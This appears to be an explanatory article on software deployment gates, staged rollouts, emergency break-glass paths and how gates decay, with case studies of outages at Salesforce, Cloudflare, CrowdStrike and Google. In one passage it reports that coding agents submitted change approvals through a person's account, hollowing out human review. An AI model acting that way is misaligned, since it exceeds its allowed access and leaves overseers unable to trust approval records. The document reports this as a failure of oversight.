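# How deployment gates are bypassed, waived and gradually reduced to formalities

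## Deployment gates and the ways a release gets past them

A deployment gate is a check that a new version of software, a configuration or an AI model must pass before it reaches users. The check may be automated, such as a test suite, or done by a person, such as a colleague who reads and approves the change. It counts as a gate only if it can stop the release. According to FINOS's *Deployment Gating*, a control standard from an open-source body for the financial industry, an organisation's other software controls are "advisory only" where no gate blocks deployment.

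Companies put gates in front of releases because working systems most often break when someone changes them. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* sorted thousands of postmortems (written accounts of an incident, its causes and the repairs) from 2010 to 2017 by what triggered the outage. New program versions accounted for 37% and configuration changes for 31%. No other trigger reached 10%.

### One change on its way to users

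Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2021) described how it releases code changes in comments to the US standards agency NIST, which reprint an account by its engineer Clare Liguori. Before an engineer commits a change to the shared code, a member of the team must review and approve it. The reviewer considers whether the code is correct and has enough tests, whether monitoring would show a fault, and whether the team could safely undo the change later. An automated pipeline then moves the change toward release, blocking any commit that lacks an approval. Ordinarily, no engineer examines the change again.

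Automated tests come next. Unit tests run the new code against simulated versions of the services it depends on. Integration tests call real services in environments that imitate production (the systems that serve customers). The last of these environments has the same alarms and deployment settings as production.

Some defects still get past tests and appear only under real traffic because, as Google's *Canarying Releases* points out, test environments differ from production and tests rarely cover every scenario. Teams usually address this by releasing a change first to a small group of systems or users, called a canary, and comparing it with the rest of the service, which serves as a control. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it handles. If it is released to a canary with 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail, instead of the 20% that would fail if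 it were released everywhere.

At AWS the canary is a single machine or container, or a small share of requests, and it typically handles at most a tenth of a region's traffic. If it stays healthy, the pipeline begins a staged rollout, first to a quiet region, then to a busy one where customers are likely to use all the new code, then to several regions at once. The pipeline pauses between steps because some faults take hours to appear. This pause, called bake time, typically lasts at least one hour after each canary and twelve hours after the first region. A change takes four or five working days to reach every region.

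Health checks determine whether each step of a rollout may proceed. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a check as a measurement, a threshold and a rule for which phases of the rollout it applies to. The threshold may be fixed (errors below 1%, say) or relative to machines that have not received the change. Relative thresholds proved more useful, since an evening surge in traffic affects both groups alike. When a check fails, most of Meta's production pipelines automatically roll back to the previous version, while some pause and call an engineer. AWS also rolls back automatically, and an alarm on any of a team's services in a region reverses all of the team's in-progress deployments there.

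### Kinds of change

Configuration is the settings that a program reads, such as a request limit or a flag that switches a feature on. At Meta, an engineer's configuration change can reach more than a million servers in seconds, according to @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*. Recovery can also be quick. In *Managing Deployments in the Age of the Microservice*, Schaevitz (2017) estimated that it takes on the order of minutes for settings that a running program picks up, hours for a program on a server and a day for a program on users' own devices.

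Gates for configuration came later than gates for code. *The Top 10 Adages in Continuous Deployment* (Parnin, Helms and colleagues, 2017) reports that many representatives at a 2015 meeting of ten companies lacked the tools to test configuration as rigorously as code. AWS now sends configuration through separate pipelines with the same safeguards as code. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), guidance from the American agencies CISA and FBI and Australia's ACSC, recommends defined phases of testing and rollout for all code and configuration changes.

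Changes to the data a program works on need different checks. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends checking the meaning of new input as well as its format, and sending an alert if a file has shrunk suspiciously. If the input looks wrong, the system should keep using the old input until a person approves the new one. A machine-learning model depends on both data and code. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes shadow testing, in which a candidate model processes the same live inputs as the current one while users see only the current model's output.

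A second classification sorts changes by how much scrutiny they receive. It comes from ITIL, a widely used framework for managing IT services. A standard change is routine, low-risk and authorised in advance. ServiceNow's *Change types* explains that such changes skip peer and board approval because they have repeatable steps and a record of success. A normal change needs an assessment in proportion to its risk. Metro State's *Change Enablement* notes that a change advisory board, a committee that reviews proposed changes to production systems, may advise on high-impact normal changes. An emergency change must be made as soon as possible, for instance to end a major incident.

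Emergency changes often take an approved route, called an emergency or break-glass path, that skips or shortens some of the normal checks. Microsoft allows a fix for the most severe class of bug to go directly to the affected systems. Fixes for the next class must go through the first group of internal users, and everything else requires the full staged rollout. AWS keeps every step but shortens the bake time and requires review by its most senior engineers.

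A bypass is any way a release reaches users without passing a gate that was meant to apply to it. Under these categories, a routine change that never goes before the board is not a bypass, but a novel change that skips the board because someone filed it as routine is.

### Hollow gates

A gate is hollow when it is as likely to stop a good release as a bad one. Its verdict may no longer depend on the release's quality, as with a test suite that passes everything, or the verdict may be accurate but have no effect, as when staff always overrule an alarm. A check that blocked three releases in ten at random would also be hollow.

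An ineffective gate is hard to recognise from its own record, because a gate that misses faults records few failures. *SWE-Prometheus* (2026), a benchmark of AI models' maintenance work on real code repositories, graded each repository's tests by planting faults in the code and checking whether the tests caught them. Tests that caught the planted faults also detected the models breaking existing behaviour in 13% of cases. The figure was 8% with weaker tests and zero with the weakest. The most likely explanation is that the weak tests missed the damage.

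Approval records have the same problem. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) found that every change in one startup's records over two weeks had a valid approval, but that coding agents had submitted some of those approvals through a person's account. The pattern goes back at least to 2019, when *Continuous Integration Theater* examined 1,270 software projects and found that a considerable number had adopted automated integration while keeping habits that defeat its purpose. Microsoft warns of teams that write tests only to turn a yellow warning green.

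### Coverage, detection and enforcement

Most failing gates are only partly hollow, and a simple model helps to describe them. To stop a bad release, a gate has to examine it, flag it and then actually hold it back. So:

**chance of stopping a bad release = coverage × detection × enforcement**

Coverage is the share of bad releases that the gate examines. Detection is the chance that the gate flags a bad release it examines. Enforcement is the chance that a flagged release is stopped. The table uses illustrative values to show what happens to 1,000 bad releases at a well-maintained gate and at the same gate after some decay.

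| | Good order | After decay |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Detection | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Enforcement | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Never examined | 50 | 200 |
| Examined but not flagged | 190 | 320 |
| Flagged but released anyway | 38 | 96 |
| Stopped | 722 | 384 |

The gate in good order stops 72% of bad releases and the decayed one 38%, so escapes rise from 28% to 62%, even though no single factor has fallen by more than a quarter. The loss is easy to overlook because tests still run, reviewers still approve releases, and some releases still get blocked. Repairing one factor recovers only part of the loss. The gate stops 51% of bad releases if only detection returns to 0.80, and 46% if only coverage or only enforcement returns to 0.95. While coverage stays at 0.80, a fifth of bad releases would still get through even with perfect detection and enforcement.

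Published figures suggest that the lower values are plausible. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores the risk of code changes. At one setting, it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of the changes that cause production incidents. For coverage, @Scale reports that Meta's automatic canary for configuration protects over 80% of the services whose failure could cause a large incident. That is a percentage of services, not of bad releases, so it is only a rough guide to coverage as the term is used here.

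### Where the model simplifies

Coverage in this model is the share of bad releases that go through the gate, and the main mistake in using it is to count all releases instead. Suppose a fifth of all releases bypass the gate. If they are as likely to be bad as the others, coverage is 0.80. If they are three times as likely to be bad, coverage drops to 0.57. If they are one-fiftieth as likely, coverage exceeds 0.99 and the bypass hardly matters.

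A well-chosen fast path can account for very little of the risk. Adams and colleagues found that changes handled by Meta's automated review caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. This does not show that human review is useless, because Meta had selected those changes for low risk and they still had to pass automated checks. Meta (2025) also reports letting more than 10,000 code changes through during a 2024 period when it would previously have frozen them, with minimal effect on production. But an urgent fix written during an outage may well be riskier than average.

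The three factors also affect one another. Any canary check will sometimes fail a safe change, and false alarms become more likely as checks are added. In a hypothetical example from @Scale, a safe change has an 86% chance of passing three checks. Adding three more, one of them very unreliable, cuts that to 23%, and removing the unreliable one raises it to 76%. An organisation that extends coverage without controlling false alarms can thus lose enforcement, because people stop trusting the results. KL and colleagues saw engineers at Meta stop investigating checks that fired often and were mostly wrong, and Google warns that operators may disable or ignore a noisy canary. The formula leaves out good releases that a gate stops by mistake, but their number strongly affects how long people keep heeding the gate. Meta's year-long effort to improve its checks reduced false positives from 12.1%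 to 2.7%.

A real release also goes through several gates. Two independent gates that each stop 72% of bad releases would together let only about 8% through. But gates are unlikely to be fully independent, because a change that bypasses the pipeline skips all of them. "Stopped" also covers both a fault that a unit test catches before anyone is affected and one that a canary catches after 5% of users have encountered it.

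### Three kinds of decay

Still, the factors are a workable way to sort what goes wrong. Coverage falls when changes bypass the gate, for example when ordinary work goes through the emergency path or a configuration system has no canary. It can also fall without anyone avoiding the gate. @Scale notes that the protected share of services shrinks as engineers create new ones, unless someone enrols them.

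A gate catches fewer problems when its checks become weaker. Reviewers with too much to read approve what they have not understood, or a team loosens a threshold to quieten an alarm. KL and colleagues describe checks that go out of date because the service changes daily while the checks stay as their owners wrote them.

Enforcement weakens when people set a gate's verdicts aside through overrides or waivers. An override is a decision to proceed despite a verdict to stop, and a waiver is recorded permission to release without meeting a stated requirement. Both have legitimate uses. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes a gate at Meta that blocks risky changes during a code freeze but lets managers allow one through for any of a set of standard reasons. FINOS requires each override to have approval from an appropriate authority, a written justification and a time limit.

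The sorting matters because the remedies differ. Improving a test won't catch a change that skips it, and tightening the rules on overrides won't stop a fault that no check has flagged. Among the bad practices listed in AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation*, skipping automated steps through manual emergency workflows lowers coverage, and releasing again without bake time lowers detection. Dropping the established process to meet a faster timeline can lower all three factors. A long run of uneventful releases can do the same through what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard as normal.

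## Emergency release paths and their use for ordinary changes

An emergency path deliberately reduces a gate's coverage because the company expects waiting to do more harm than the added risk. This makes sense only for real emergencies, but engineers often have reasons to send other changes the same way.

### Why a bypass has to exist

The normal deployment pipeline may be too slow during an outage, or may itself be down. *Break Glass in Case of Emergency* (2024), an engineer's account that draws on practice at the software company Yext, points out that tests take time and that trying a change in staging (a rehearsal copy of production) takes about twice as long as deploying it directly. Rolling back may be quick, but it doesn't help if a release did not cause the problem.

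On 4 October 2021, Facebook's service failed, along with most of the tools its engineers needed to repair it. According to Facebook (2021), someone doing routine maintenance issued a command to assess available capacity on the backbone, the network linking the company's data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. An audit tool should have blocked it but had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, are set to stop announcing their location to the internet when they cannot reach the data centres. Once they stopped, nobody outside could find Facebook.

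Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres over the network, and without DNS many of their tools for investigating outages no longer worked. The out-of-band connection, a separate route for outages, was down too. Facebook sent people to the sites, but it had deliberately made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify even with physical access. Krebs on Security (2021) relayed a New York Times reporter's account that employees' badges no longer let them into Facebook's buildings. Press coverage listed in Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reported that the outage lasted six hours.

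Facebook considered the slower recovery worth accepting for better day-to-day security. That is reasonable if such outages are rare, but it doesn't account for the loss of the out-of-band connection. The company did not explain that loss and declined to give Communications of the ACM any detail beyond its published account. An emergency path is of little use if it fails together with the system it is meant to repair. Facebook credits its regular drills for large failures with bringing services back without a second crash, although it had never rehearsed the loss of the whole backbone.

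Approval rules can also delay a repair when the tools still work. During an outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud on 16 September 2023, another team's approval process hindered the engineers trying to limit the damage, according to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes.

Google notes that releasing a security fix quickly makes it more likely to beat attackers, but leaves less time for testing and may spread a serious new bug. A good emergency path therefore saves time while cutting as little checking as possible.

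### What a sound emergency path includes

GitLab and Google have both published their emergency procedures in some detail. GitLab sells a platform for storing and releasing code and runs part of its own release process on it, so a fault in GitLab.com can block the change that would fix it. The procedure in GitLab's *Break-glass*, written after one such incident, lets engineers submit a server configuration change to a normally read-only copy of the repository on a separate machine. Google's procedures mostly concern emergency access to running systems, which also lets engineers bypass the release checks by changing production by hand.

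GitLab allows its emergency route only during an active incident of severity 1 or 2, when its usual pipeline is broken or unavailable and the fix needs a configuration change. It explicitly rules out routine changes. For other emergencies, including critical security vulnerabilities, GitLab has staff declare an incident first and make the change as part of handling it. Google has a similar rule for its more sensitive services, where the request must cite an ongoing production emergency, according to Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* (2024). Tying the change to an incident lets a colleague check whether the emergency exists.

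*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of a Google book on secure systems, recommends generally limiting break-glass (emergency) access to the engineers responsible for keeping the service running. For one kind of access, it also recommends limiting use to "panic rooms", locations with extra physical security. GitLab's emergency route requires owner rights on the repository, but an engineer without them can use a shared administrator account, so a repair doesn't have to wait for one particular person. The shared account also makes it harder to tell from the log who did what, which may be why GitLab wants a written record afterwards of what was released, when, and by whom.

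The two companies differ on whether one person may act alone. GitLab lets the on-call engineer approve their own change after discussing it with others on the emergency call. Google requires a second authorised person for its most critical services, even in an emergency. The only exception is a lockout, when nobody can get in by the usual means, for which Google keeps access keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole session. A second approver helps only if they can refuse, and Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to reject a request from a manager or from someone standing at their desk.

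Google grants temporary membership of a privileged role, which expires automatically, typically in less than a day. GitLab's engineers switch on a repository setting and have to switch it off by hand. The instructions list the switch-off step twice, presumably because people forget it once the incident is over. Automatic expiry is safer, since a forgotten setting leaves the bypass open for the next ordinary change.

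Emergency releases are recorded most reliably when the logging is automatic. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* describes a system in which an engineer can add a label to force through a release even if policy would block it. The audit log records the event whether or not the release broke the policy. At Yext, a monitoring service opened a ticket whenever someone deployed from outside the pipeline. Logs also need enough detail to show what was done. Barrett and colleagues point out that a record of an engineer opening a command session reveals little about what happened in it, and they therefore prefer tools that accept a small set of specific commands.

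Emergency release paths differ in which checks they keep. GitLab's emergency changes still go to staging first and reach production only if staging succeeds. Urgent code patches still go through version control, and the person on call reviews them. AWS's shortened rollout also keeps some checks. Yext was much more permissive, letting its engineers skip code review with a "To Be Reviewed" flag, promote a build that had failed its tests or, after a loud warning, deploy from a laptop.

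If nobody else approved a GitLab change during the emergency, another team member reviews it afterwards. Barrett and colleagues suggest reviewing the past week's break-glass events at a team meeting, because teammates know the work well enough to notice an odd request. The team can also use the meeting to find gaps in its normal tools, since an engineer who needs emergency access for a particular task often has no safe ordinary way to do it. Google uses its audits to make such access rarer.

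**Return to the normal pipeline.** An emergency fix leaves production running a change that the official code does not contain. GitLab engineers make the fix in a copy of the main repository, which is regularly overwritten from the original. They have to pause the copying, or the next update will silently undo the fix. After the incident, they submit the same change to the main repository and restart the copying once it is merged. Yext required emergency fixes to be redeployed through the normal pipeline within seven days. Although the change has reached users by then, the full set of tests can still find a fault that has not yet caused trouble.

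Finally, Barrett and colleagues advise testing the path regularly. Facebook found out during an outage that its out-of-band connection did not work.

### Salesforce's Emergency Break Fix

On 11 May 2021, the online business software provider Salesforce had a worldwide outage. According to a copy of its status notice in Pingoru's *FatTail incident* (2021), the company became aware of the problem at 21:08 UTC and gave the all-clear at 02:20, a little over five hours later. Monitoring reported by S&P Global (2021) also places the start very close to 21:08.

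A small DNS change caused the Salesforce outage. iTnews' *Failed DNS server restarts caused Salesforce outage*, which draws on the company's final analysis, reports that Salesforce wanted an existing Australian data centre and a new computing environment to be able to look up each other's addresses before planned maintenance. An engineer made the change with a script that Salesforce had used for three years without problems.

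The engineer sent the change out as an Emergency Break Fix. Salesforce reserves this path for urgent, unplanned changes that prevent or remedy an incident of severity 0, 1 or 2, according to its report, as quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Subverting the process*. No such incident was under way or imminent. Using the emergency path meant that the change did not go through the extensive review that a standard change receives. The engineer also skipped the usual staggered rollout, so the change went to DNS servers in all of Salesforce's data centres.

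It exposed an existing fault. During the change, each DNS server had to restart. The script gave the running program too little time to shut down cleanly and delete a small file that marks it as running. The start-up script checks for that file and exits if it finds it, to avoid starting the program twice. On many servers the file was still there, so the program never restarted.

Customers lost access to most of Salesforce's main products. The company's status page went down under the traffic, and login problems kept customers from filing support requests. Staff restored DNS by hand, one data centre at a time.

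A staggered rollout would probably have confined the failure to the first few data centres, because a server that does not restart is easy to notice. The missing review may have mattered less, because a reviewer would have seen a minor DNS change and a script with a three-year record, and would have had little reason to examine how the servers shut down.

Salesforce acknowledged that it lacked automation with safeguards for DNS changes and that its controls were too weak to enforce its change process. It removed the script and suspended all DNS changes. But it also wrote that the engineer had "subverted the known policy" and that it had taken "appropriate disciplinary action".

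Lorin Hochstein, who writes the Surfing Complexity blog, objected that Salesforce's report gave no hint of the engineer's reasoning. Hochstein argued that people make decisions for reasons that make sense to them, so an investigation should find out what those reasons were. Engineers may often have used the emergency path this way, or this one may have been under unusual time pressure. Salesforce's availability chief, Dieken, did not seem to know the reason. SRE Weekly's *Issue #272* (2021) quotes Dieken as saying that the employee chose a global deployment "for whatever reason that we don't understand".

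A reader of Hochstein's post guessed that staggering the change took more manual work, and that an engineer who trusted the script may have thought many manual steps were riskier than one global change. If so, Salesforce needed to make the safer, staggered procedure simpler than the global one.

Hochstein's objection holds even if the engineer deserved blame. Disciplining the engineer is a plausible remedy if the misjudgement was theirs alone, but it does little if half the department uses the emergency path to get work done. Readers can't tell from Salesforce's report which was the case.

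### Why engineers declare emergencies

Hochstein describes a double bind in which engineers face consequences for working too slowly and also for breaking a process that slows them down. A simple inequality helps to show which way they are likely to go. An engineer with an ordinary change gains from using the emergency path when:

**value of the delay avoided > expected penalty + expected harm**

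All three terms cover only the engineer's own gains and losses. The expected penalty is the chance that someone challenges the use, multiplied by the penalty for being caught. The expected harm is the extra chance of an outage from skipping checks, multiplied by the harm an outage would do to the engineer. Customers and colleagues suffer most of the harm from an outage, so a choice that is good for the engineer can be bad for the company. Few people would do this calculation consciously, but the pressures are still real.

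Suppose the engineer loses two hours to chasing approvals and reworking the change for each day of waiting. Getting caught skipping the checks is as bad for the engineer as losing 20 hours. Skipping them also adds a 0.5% chance of an outage, in which the engineer would lose 40 hours and the company 5,000. The table compares four arrangements using these invented figures.

| Arrangement | Hours saved by the engineer | Expected cost to the engineer | Worth using the path? |
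|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day wait, 5% of uses challenged | 4 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Half-day wait, 5% of uses challenged | 1 | 1.2 | No |
| Two-day wait, 25% of uses challenged | 4 | 5.2 | No |
| Two-day wait, uses challenged only after an outage | 4 | 0.3 | Yes |

With a two-day wait and few challenges, the engineer saves four hours while the company can expect to lose 25. Cutting the wait to half a day or checking a quarter of all uses removes the temptation without any change in the penalty. Punishing engineers only when something breaks has almost no effect, because breakages are so unlikely. If the odds of an outage are one in 200, the engineer would have to lose 800 hours after one to outweigh the four hours saved. Salesforce took disciplinary action after an outage, and the published excerpts do not show whether anyone had been checking the uses that went well. Most emergency changes do go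 well. In a study by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, summarised in Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*, 1.5% of them failed, compared with 1.6% of other changes.

Harsher penalties can also delay urgent fixes, because an engineer who isn't sure whether a fault is severe enough for an emergency release may wait for permission while it spreads. Checking more emergency releases, with mild consequences for honest mistakes, avoids much of that delay.

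Slow review also raises emergency use in a second way, by making ordinary work urgent. If a change advisory board meets once a week and teams need their changes live within three days of finishing them, four in seven changes finished at random times will miss their deadline. With a daily meeting, none would. An engineer facing such a deadline can sincerely call a change urgent even though nothing is broken. Salesforce's change may have been an example, since it had to precede planned maintenance, but the company never confirmed any time pressure.

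The wording of the rule affects how broadly people can interpret it. Salesforce's definition covered changes that prevent an incident, and an engineer could describe almost any fix that way. GitLab requires an active incident, which leaves less room for interpretation.

Heavy use of the emergency path can then lead to more of it. Someone has to review emergency changes afterwards and put them through the normal pipeline, and if the same people handle the ordinary queue, that queue gets longer. This is inferred from how the process works, and there is little direct evidence for it. Barrett and colleagues do observe, about testing, that people without an adequate framework will test in production and get around the controls. Old technology appears to be a cause as well as slow review. The British regulator found that firms with less of it were less likely to need emergency fixes.

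### How often emergency access becomes routine

The clearest measurement concerns access to hospital data, not software releases. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic patient records. The system granted access by role but let staff make an exception when they needed a record outside the usual pattern. Such a bypass is hard to avoid in medicine. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that care is often unpredictable and that in a crisis a clinician's need for information comes before privacy.

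Rostad and Edsberg concluded that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. A later article, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives rounded figures for what appears to be the same study. Staff had authorised their own access to about half of 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of users had done this.

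The logs were also of little use for catching abuse. They were enormous, and the reasons staff gave were often preset options or uninformative text, so Rostad and Edsberg judged an audit for misuse infeasible. A simulation in a Norwegian thesis, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, similarly showed that checking even a few percent of the entries at a large hospital would be a very big job. This is a serious problem for any emergency path that relies on later review, because a team can't discuss thousands of uses at a weekly meeting.

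Rostad and Edsberg used the reasons that were informative to work out what ordinary access should have allowed. In her thesis, Rostad also recommends fitting access rules to how care actually proceeds. Google reached the same conclusion from its break-glass reviews.

The hospital figures are a poor guide to how often engineers misuse emergency releases. Clinicians open records all day, and opening one risks privacy without changing how the system runs. A bad release can take a service down for everyone, which gives colleagues more reason to notice it.

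For software, the published evidence is mostly indirect. Google Cloud describes temporary access to its most sensitive production roles as "exceedingly rare" but gives no number. In a talk published by USENIX (2019), Google estimated that about 13% of the outages it considered could have been prevented or made milder by Zero Touch Prod, its programme to replace direct human changes to production with automation, software checks and audited emergency access. That figure gives a rough idea of how much unchecked manual changes contribute to outages, but it doesn't measure how many of those changes people passed off as emergencies.

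A company could count how many of its own emergency releases were for ordinary changes. Google attaches a structured reference, such as a ticket number, to logged events so that software can check them. If every emergency release carried an incident number, a company could easily calculate the share with no qualifying incident. At Salesforce, that share would have shown whether the engineer's choice to use the emergency path was unusual.

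## Changes that never meet the gate

Many changes to configuration, data and security rules go through a channel that has no staged rollout. They can reach every server within seconds, while the company's code takes days. Engineers who use this channel break no rule and, unlike those who misuse an emergency path, don't have to choose to bypass the gate.

Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, used both kinds of channel. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes how the company released new software over hours or days, first to a site that served only employees, then to some non-paying customers, then to three canary sites and finally to the whole network. The company deliberately sent rules for its firewall, which blocks malicious requests, everywhere at once.

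On 2 July 2019, Cloudflare released a firewall rule meant to observe traffic without blocking any. The change had been approved and had passed its automated tests, but the tests did not measure processor use. The rule exhausted the processors that handle Cloudflare's web traffic worldwide, and the service went down for 27 minutes. A fast channel may well include review and testing, as this one did, but it lacked a canary stage, in which a change first goes to a small share of traffic. A canary would probably have caught the fault before it reached most customers.

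### Why companies build fast channels

Cloudflare built its fast channel, Quicksilver, mainly to distribute customers' settings. Plouviez explains in *Introducing Quicksilver* that each data centre must keep serving websites even if it loses contact with central control, so every server needs its own copy of those settings. When a customer changes where its traffic should go, the new setting has to reach 200 cities within seconds. Graham-Cumming reports that by 2019 Quicksilver was distributing about 350 changes a second, and 99% of them reached every machine within 2.3 seconds.

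Cloudflare's own teams used the same system. Instant delivery is reasonable for customers' settings, because a mistake normally harms only the customer who made it. Cloudflare's own settings were delivered just as fast, even though a mistake in one of them can harm every customer.

Security companies also have to keep up with attackers. In May 2019, Cloudflare used its fast channel to release a firewall rule against a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint. Attempts to exploit the flaw had surged soon after public announcements, and the rule protected customers who had not yet installed the fix.

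Configuration also looks less dangerous than code. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers with a faulty file. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes files of this type as "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver". That is accurate, but software at the core of the operating system read the file and acted on it. Engineering tools can reinforce the distinction. *FIRE* (2026), an account of a system for running experiments on software changes, explains that engineers can trace which programs a code change affects through the build graph, a map of the files that go into each program. A configuration change can alter a program's behaviour without appearing in the graph, so a check that relies on the graph will miss it.

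A staged rollout of the code gives limited protection, because it tests only the parts of a program that run under current settings and data. A fault elsewhere can pass every stage and go unnoticed until a configuration change activates it. If that change is applied everywhere at once, the failure also occurs everywhere at once. The outages of 2024 and 2025 described below all happened this way.

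### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

In early December 2025, Cloudflare was protecting customers against a critical vulnerability in React, a framework for building web pages. Cloudflare's firewall holds the body of each request in memory while checking it for attacks. According to Cloudflare (2025), the company began raising this buffer from 128 KB to 1 MB to protect as many customers as possible, since 1 MB is the default limit in Next.js, a widely used framework based on React.

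The buffer change went out through the gradual deployment system. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time and it had no effect on customer traffic, so they decided to switch it off.

They did this through the global configuration system, which has no gradual rollout. A firewall rule consists of a filter that selects traffic and an action such as "block" or "log". The test tool used the action "execute", which makes the firewall evaluate another set of rules, in this case the ones under test. To disable the tool, the engineers used a killswitch built to turn off misbehaving rules quickly. They followed the standard procedure, and the killswitch had worked in several earlier incidents, but nobody had ever applied it to an "execute" rule.

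Cloudflare's older proxy software, which handles requests on their way to customers' websites, correctly skipped the test rules but then tried to read their results, which did not exist. The error made the request fail. The fault had been in the code for many years. Almost every request failed for customers who were on the older proxy and used Cloudflare's managed firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic that Cloudflare served. The newer proxy, written in a language that prevents this kind of error, kept working.

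The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within a minute. The first automated alerts came at 08:50, too late to limit the spread. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back at 09:12, about 25 minutes after the trouble began. A gradual rollout would have helped a great deal because the failure was immediate and obvious. If 1% of servers had received the change first, and the vulnerable traffic was evenly spread, about 0.3% of requests would have failed instead of 28%.

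The change that switched off the test tool went everywhere at once because the killswitch got its instructions from the global configuration system, not because of any urgency. It was housekeeping, and nothing in Cloudflare's account suggests that it had to take effect within seconds. Cloudflare released the buffer change, the actual security measure, gradually.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

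Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage 17 days earlier. Cloudflare (2025) traces it to a file used by its bot-detection system, which estimates whether a request comes from a person or a program. A database query generated a new version of the file every five minutes. Cloudflare sent each version to all its machines so that detection could keep up with new kinds of bot.

That day, engineers were changing permissions on the database. The new permissions gave the query access to a second set of tables, so it began to return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, the traits the detection model uses, and the proxy software had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the file over the limit. The newer proxy crashed when it read the file, while the older one kept running but scored all traffic as if it came from bots. The first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC, and core traffic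 was largely back to normal by 14:30.

The permissions change was going out gradually, to one part of the database after another. This gave no protection, because any file that an updated part produced went to the whole network. The gradual rollout also made the problem harder to diagnose, because good and bad files alternated depending on which part had run the query. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

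After the November outage, Cloudflare put its global configuration system under review and told customers it planned changes to stop a single update from causing such widespread damage. Cloudflare believes these changes would have helped on 5 December, but it had not finished deploying them by then. *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan Cloudflare published two weeks after the December outage, identifies the ability to change configuration worldwide within seconds as the main thing the two outages had in common.

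### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon product includes a sensor, a program that runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of the sensor went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content, the files that tell an installed sensor which behaviour to look for, had no staged rollout, and the option to stay behind did not apply to it.

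In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a feature to the sensor to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch went unnoticed partly because the tests and the first content files used a wildcard for the 21st input. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value.

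On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more pieces of content for the feature, one of which required a specific value in the 21st input. The validator, a program that checks content before release, was written as if the sensor would supply 21 inputs, so it passed this content. The sensor then tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate of about 8.5 million affected devices. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines, among other organisations.

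CrowdStrike had some reason to hurry. Its *Technical Details* says the update targeted malicious pipes newly observed in attacks. But CrowdStrike also describes the release as part of regular operations, and says it went ahead because of the stress test in March, trust in the validator, and the success of earlier deployments.

None of the four earlier deployments of this kind used the 21st input, so their success did not show that content using it would work. The stress test had used different content, and the validator checked the new content against an incorrect definition. CrowdStrike therefore had no results from running the new content on a real sensor, which even a small canary release would have provided.

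CrowdStrike withdrew the content after 78 minutes. This protected computers that came online later, but it did not fix those already stuck in reboot loops, because they no longer worked well enough to receive the correction. About 99% of Windows sensors were online again ten days after the update.

### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's full incident report. The failure was in Service Control, which checks that each request to Google's APIs is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google added more quota checks to Service Control. The new code had a fault, but Google released it region by region without trouble because no existing policy triggered the fault.

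On 12 June, a new quota policy arrived with some fields left blank by mistake. In a preliminary report, Google (2025) described it as an invalid automated update. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's databases copied the policy to every region within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blank fields and crashed repeatedly in each region, disrupting dozens of products, including Gmail and Google Cloud Storage.

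Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes. Google had built a "red button" to turn off the new checks and finished rolling it out within 40 minutes of the start of the outage. But in one large region, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database, and recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

Google wrote that a feature flag would have caught the problem in staging. A feature flag is a setting that keeps new code inactive until engineers turn it on, which Google does for internal projects first and then region by region. But the flag would have contained this fault only if a policy with blank fields had arrived while the new checks were active in a few places. If the checks had already been active everywhere, the same policy would have crashed every region. Copying the policy gradually would have limited the damage in either case. Google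 also promised to do this, even for data that the business needs to match worldwide almost instantly.

### Why the gate was missing

In each of these outages, the company had designed a channel without a staged rollout, and the direct fix is to add one. Two other causes contributed to some of the outages.

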